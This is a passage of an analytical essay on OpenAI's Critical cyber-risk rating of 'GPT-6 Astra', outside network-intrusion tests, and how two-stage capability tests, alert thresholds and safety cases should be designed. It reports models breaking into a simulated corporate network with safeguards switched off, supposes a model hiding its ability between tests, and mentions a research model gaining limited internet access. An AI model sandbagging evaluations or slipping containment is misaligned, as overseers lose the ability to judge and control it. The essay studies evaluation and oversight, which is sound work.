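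This evidence doesn't obviously fit the definition. One way to meet it is to develop exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI's announcement describes two expert-led targets. The security company Irregular tested the model with OpenAI and reported more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest group. One browser attack was tested with the sandbox switched off, so Astra didn't have to escape it. Irregular concluded that Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets.

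Both results can be right. Irregular may have meant something stricter by "fully hardened" than OpenAI meant by "hardened", and the testers used different targets. OpenAI's successes are stronger evidence than Irregular's failures, because better elicitation might have turned those failures into successes.

A Critical rating can halt development, but OpenAI announced this one together with its judgement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and published the system card two days later. OpenAI had already taken most of the precautions the rating called for, so staff had less reason to avoid the finding. Taking precautions early may therefore help staff be more honest in a later assessment, and reduce the risk while that assessment is under way.

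### What OpenAI had settled beforehand

OpenAI had decided in advance what a Critical rating meant and what its main consequence would be, but it worked out much of the procedure during the episode.

| Step | When OpenAI settled it |
|---|---|
| What counts as Critical | In version 2 of its framework, in 2025 |
| Safeguards during development for a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it | In the same document |
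| Who decides | In the same document |
| Which precautions to take while a Critical rating was uncertain | In August 2026, although OpenAI had also tightened controls in 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology |
| The test with 20 newer flaws | After OpenAI began to suspect contamination |
| The security requirements for restarting paused training | In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident |

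OpenAI's August slowdown came earlier than the wording of its framework's passage on development required. That passage applies to a model that "reaches" the Critical threshold, and on August 7 OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* nevertheless describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

Improvising the precautions did little harm, because OpenAI could adjust them as it learned more. Improvising the second test would have been a bigger problem if Astra had done badly on it, because the test was much better suited to confirming the danger than to ruling it out. OpenAI hadn't announced a score that would clear the model, so outsiders couldn't have checked a reassuring conclusion. Even if Astra had failed on all 20 flaws, its true success rate on similar ones could have been as high as 14%, which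 would still be worrying for attacks on a browser used by billions of people.

### The British test in December

Stronger outside evidence came three months after the rating. The UK AI Security Institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run and that Sol never did.

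Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its networks before. It said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

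If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, with 95% confidence. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run used the same one. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do without safeguards or active defenders, but it doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company.

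OpenAI couldn't have used these results to decide whether to release the original Astra, but outsiders can still use them to check its judgement. If both models had failed every run, outsiders would have had more reason to think that OpenAI had set the threshold for Critical too low.

### A worked example with two tests

Suppose 10% of the models a developer builds are dangerous without precautions. A quick first test flags 95% of the dangerous ones and clears 70% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 270 of the 900 safe ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

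95 / (95 + 270) ≈ 26%

The developer then gives the flagged models a second test, which catches 90% of dangerous models and clears 95% of safe ones. It flags 85.5 of the 95 dangerous models and 13.5 of the 270 safe ones, on average. For a model that both tests flag, the chance of danger rises to

85.5 / (85.5 + 13.5) ≈ 86%

That may be enough to justify a lasting and expensive response. But if the second test can also lift the precautions, it will wrongly clear 9.5 dangerous models that the first test caught. With the five that the first test missed, the share of dangerous models missed rises from 5% to 14.5%.

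The order of the tests and the power of each one matter as much as their accuracy:

| Procedure | Dangerous models left without precautions (of 100) | Safe models left with precautions (of 900) | Models that take the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 5 | 270 | 0 |
| Second test only, for every model | 10 | 45 | 1,000 |
| Second test for flagged models, which can lift the precautions | 14.5 | 13.5 | 365 |
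| Both tests for every model, with precautions if either flags it | 0.5 | 301.5 | 1,000 |

A developer that wants to avoid missing dangerous models could let the second test add a heavier response but not remove the first precautions. The miss rate would then stay at 5%, but 270 safe models would remain restricted.

#### When the second test should lift precautions

The second test clears 9.5 dangerous models and 256.5 safe ones that the first test flagged. A model cleared this way still has a 3.6% chance of being dangerous, compared with 0.8% for one that the first test never flagged. If the developer's threshold for taking precautions is a 1% chance of danger, the developer should keep the precautions even though the model passed the better test.

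Lifting the precautions frees 27 safe models from them for every dangerous one. This is worthwhile only if a dangerous model without precautions does less than 27 times the damage done by unnecessary precautions on a safe model. To bring the chance that a cleared model is dangerous below 1%, the second test would have to catch more than 97% of dangerous models.

#### If the two tests make the same mistakes

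These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent. Among dangerous models, missing one on the first test doesn't change the chance of missing it on the second, and the same is true of false alarms among safe models.

Shared false alarms can make a second flag much weaker evidence of danger. Suppose half of the 270 safe models flagged by the first test had memorized its answers, and the second test reuses the same items. The second test will flag all 135 of those models again, along with about seven of the other 135. A model flagged twice then has only a 38% chance of being dangerous, instead of 86%.

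Shared misses matter less in this example. Total misses fall to 10% if the second test misses every dangerous model that the first test missed, and rise to 15% if the two tests miss entirely different models. These limits hold only while the second test catches 90% of dangerous models overall. A model that learns to hide its ability between the two tests would lower that rate, and total misses could be much higher.

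### How to design the second stage

The second test shouldn't reuse the questions that caused concern in the first. The 20 newer flaws OpenAI used met this condition. A developer can commit to a rule for choosing items before knowing what they are, such as using every serious V8 flaw disclosed in the two months before the test. That rule would have given OpenAI less freedom to choose flaws that Astra would handle especially well or badly.

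Having a separate team run the second test can reduce bias. The people who first noticed the danger may be attached to their finding, and the people waiting to release the model may want it overturned. If either group runs the second test, its choices of prompts and tools could bias both results in the same way. A separate team can also try methods that the first team didn't think of. For Astra, OpenAI had tests from an outside company as well as its own, but made the final judgement itself.

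The developer can lift the precautions either because the model turns out to lack the capability or because stronger safeguards now make the capability safe enough. These reasons need different evidence, so the developer should say beforehand which one it is using. OpenAI restarted its main training run on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place, and four days later announced that Astra was Critical. It resumed work because it considered its protections adequate, even though the evidence of danger had grown.

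In that case, safeguards need their own test. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a clear improvement, but OpenAI didn't announce in August what rate it would require, and refusals are only one layer of protection.

A precaution that was easy to accept for two weeks may be hard to justify after six months, so the developer should set a date for the second test and say what happens if it isn't finished by then. The precautions should normally continue, because otherwise anyone who wanted to release the model could end them by delaying the test. Continuing them also gives the people they burden a reason to finish the test.

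OpenAI uses a much faster version of this rule in its monitoring. Detectors inside the model pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators, which alert staff if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

### Alert thresholds and safety cases

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has an earlier first stage. Under the February 2025 version, the company sets an "alert threshold" on certain tests to flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing. When a model reaches the threshold, DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, but DeepMind concluded that it hadn't reached the critical level.

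The right margin depends on how often the developer tests and how fast scores rise. If scores on some test rise by four points a month and the developer runs it every three months, the alert has to be at least 12 points below the critical level. If progress speeds up to eight points a month, the same alert can come too late, and the developer has to widen the margin or test more often.

An alert leads to closer study and planning, whereas OpenAI's August announcement came with immediate restrictions. An early enough alert gives a developer more time. But because the response is left open, outsiders may struggle to tell whether the developer did anything useful with that time. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies that trail the leading developers, also begins with preliminary tests that need few resources and places "pre-hazard" thresholds before the hazardous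 ones.

OpenAI has begun to move towards requiring itself to justify each major training run, whether or not a test has raised an alarm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in other safety-critical industries already write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing AI systems as well as deploying them.

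OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models improve, which makes the safety argument harder to get right than in aviation or nuclear power.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the guidelines are supposed to work:

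- The training team explains how it has handled alignment, containment and monitoring.
- Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
- If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run.

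Exploratory work is useful in this system because an unexpected finding can undermine an argument that the developer has already accepted. The developer doesn't need a threshold for that finding, as long as it has written down its assumptions clearly enough for someone to notice that one of them is false.

A safety case also resembles the procedures in the table that give every model the more demanding test. It doesn't rely on a quick first test to decide which models deserve attention, but it takes more staff time, and reviewers who want the run to continue may accept a weak argument. The dissenting report and the vetoes should help prevent this, although the people named as holding them work for OpenAI. The guidelines also give internal oversight bodies access to the documents and call for auditors to have enough access to check them.

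### Slow tests and lasting precautions

A thorough second test may take longer to build than the model stays current. Building the Zero Energy test took five months, about twice as long as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and both models solved it the first time the institute ran them on it. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, had expected the test to last much longer. Constantin (2026) had already reported in July, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, that models were becoming too capable for the tests of their hacking skills.

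This is a serious problem for tests that need new laboratories, networks or large groups of participants. It is less serious when the developer can refresh a test quickly. OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to a rating in less than four weeks. A slow test can still inform a decision about later models if the developer keeps precautions in place for each successor until the result arrives, though the precautions may never end if every new model raises a new doubt.

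Permanent precautions also have downsides, and some of them reduce safety. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also block some legitimate work by companies and agencies trying to fix their own flaws. At launch, OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and it gave a small group of testers access to the advanced cyber features first. If a model would have found flaws before attackers did, withholding it from defenders adds to C in the cost rule.

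Commercial pressure works in the opposite direction. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* warned that the pause might not last, and noted that Anthropic had already withdrawn its own commitment to pause. While the restrictions were in force, OpenAI said it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). This suggests the second stage was meant to decide when to release the model and with what safeguards, more than whether to release it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but neither was stopping.

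OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before release and rated Astra Critical when it could have argued for a lower rating, but this doesn't show that its precautions lasted long enough. About three weeks after restarting its main run, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1, because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes that pause and the tighter controls that followed. The August restart may have been reasonable given the evidence OpenAI had then, but a fuller test of its containment might have found the weakness before the model gained access.
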